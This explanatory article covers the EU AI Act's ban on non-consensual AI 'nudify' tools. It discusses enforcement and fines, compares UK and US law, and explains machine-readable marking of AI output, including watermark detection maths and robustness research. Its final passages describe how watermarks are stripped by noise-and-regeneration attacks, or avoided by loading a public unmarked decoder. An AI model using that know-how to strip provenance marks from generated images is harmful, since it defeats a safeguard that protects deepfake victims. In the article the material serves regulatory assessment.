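A breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), national authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court.

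The AI Office is responsible for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into very large online platforms. Grok on X seems to meet both conditions. A national authority would normally handle a small nudify site built on someone else's downloadable model.

On the first day of the ban, the Commission also used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps from spreading. Questioning these companies may have more effect than pursuing each site, since many visitors arrive through search.

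Entrevue identifies sites hosted outside the EU as a particular difficulty. British experience supports this concern. Since July 2025, UK law has required sites with pornographic content to verify visitors' ages. Of the 163 nudify sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach from Britain, two verified ages, 61 asked visitors to click a button confirming their age, and 100 had no check or warning. Operators often run several sites on shared infrastructure, and some convert card payments into cryptocurrency in the background, which makes it harder for payment companies to cut them off.

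Attack of the Fanboy summarizes other objections. Some national authorities may lack the legal powers to enforce the ban. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, argues that the ban burdens victims, who have to show that they are identifiable in the picture. The researcher Silvia Semenzin would prefer to make whoever created or shared a picture prove consent.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban to make such pictures harder to create and to force at least the large companies to think more about safeguards. The second effect seems more likely, because a company with a known address and a large turnover has much more to lose by breaking the law than an anonymous operator who can reopen under a new name.

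### British and American law

The European ban mainly regulates products, while British law goes further in punishing the people who make the pictures. Since February 6, 2026, it has been a crime in the UK to create an intimate picture of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026, also makes it a crime to supply nudification tools.

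The main federal law in the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, covers the publication of both real pictures and AI-made ones that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. States have their own laws, some of them broader.

| Conduct | European Union | United Kingdom | United States, Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the picture | Banned for professional users; national law for others | Crime, as is asking for one | Not covered |
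| Publishing it | National criminal law | Crime | Crime, as are certain threats to publish |
| Supplying the tool | Banned if intended for this or without adequate safeguards | Crime for nudification tools | Not covered |
| Removal by platforms | Duty to act on notices, without a fixed deadline | 48 hours after a report | 48 hours after a valid request, since May 2026 |

A provider that operates in Britain, the United States and Europe can't rely on one compliance test. Fast removal would satisfy one duty in Britain and the United States, but it wouldn't make up for missing safeguards under the European ban. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue criticizes British law for not fully applying the duties of the Online Safety Act to app stores.

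### Machine-readable marks and how well they survive

The AI Act also requires providers to mark generated pictures, audio, video and text so that software can recognize them. Systems launched since August 2, 2026, have had to comply from the start, and older ones since December 2. According to Cnews.cz, a visible label alone isn't enough. Deployers have a separate duty to tell people when they are looking at a deepfake.

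Marking an image as AI-generated can reduce deception, but it doesn't undo the harm of a fake nude. The Romanian news report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* quotes the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying that being open about such content and removing it later are far from enough.

The provider can attach a signed record of the picture's origin to the file or hide a watermark in the pixels. The record is easy to read and hard to forge, but a screenshot doesn't copy it and some websites delete it when they process an upload. A watermark can survive both because it is part of the picture.

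A watermark usually encodes a short string of bits, and the detector checks how many of them match the provider's string. Suppose the string has 48 bits and the detector requires at least 41 matches. In an unmarked picture, each bit matches by chance half the time. If the bits are independent, the false positive rate is

$$\sum_{i=41}^{48}\binom{48}{i}\,2^{-48}\approx 3\times10^{-7}$$

or about one in three million. A platform that checks 100 million unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag about 31. The watermark survives compression or cropping as long as these change no more than seven of its bits. A lower threshold would make it hardier but increase the number of false alarms.

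Tests suggest that good watermarks survive ordinary edits. Stable Signature, which Fernandez and others presented in 2023, trains the decoder of a latent diffusion model to put a watermark in every picture. Its designers still detected over 90 percent of pictures after cropping them to 10 percent of their content, with a false positive rate below one in a million.

Deliberate removal is much more effective. Zhao and others (2023) tested RivaGAN, a watermark known for its resilience. Conventional methods such as compression and blurring removed at most 3 percent of the marks, but adding noise to the pictures and reconstructing them with a generative model removed 93 to 99 percent. Pleimling and colleagues later used a similar method against artists' protections.

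An assessor should therefore test ordinary handling and deliberate removal separately. To test ordinary handling, the assessor can save several hundred generated pictures at different levels of compression, crop and resize them, take screenshots, and pass them through the platforms where users are likely to post them. The report should give the detection rate after each step and the false positive rate on unmarked pictures. A high detection rate means that the watermark helps to label pictures from users who aren't trying to hide anything, but a picture with no detectable watermark may still be AI-generated.

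Providers of downloadable models have less control over the watermark. If the program adds it after generation, a user can delete that step. A watermark trained into the decoder is harder to avoid, but if the original decoder is public, as Stable Diffusion's is, a user can load that unmarked version instead.
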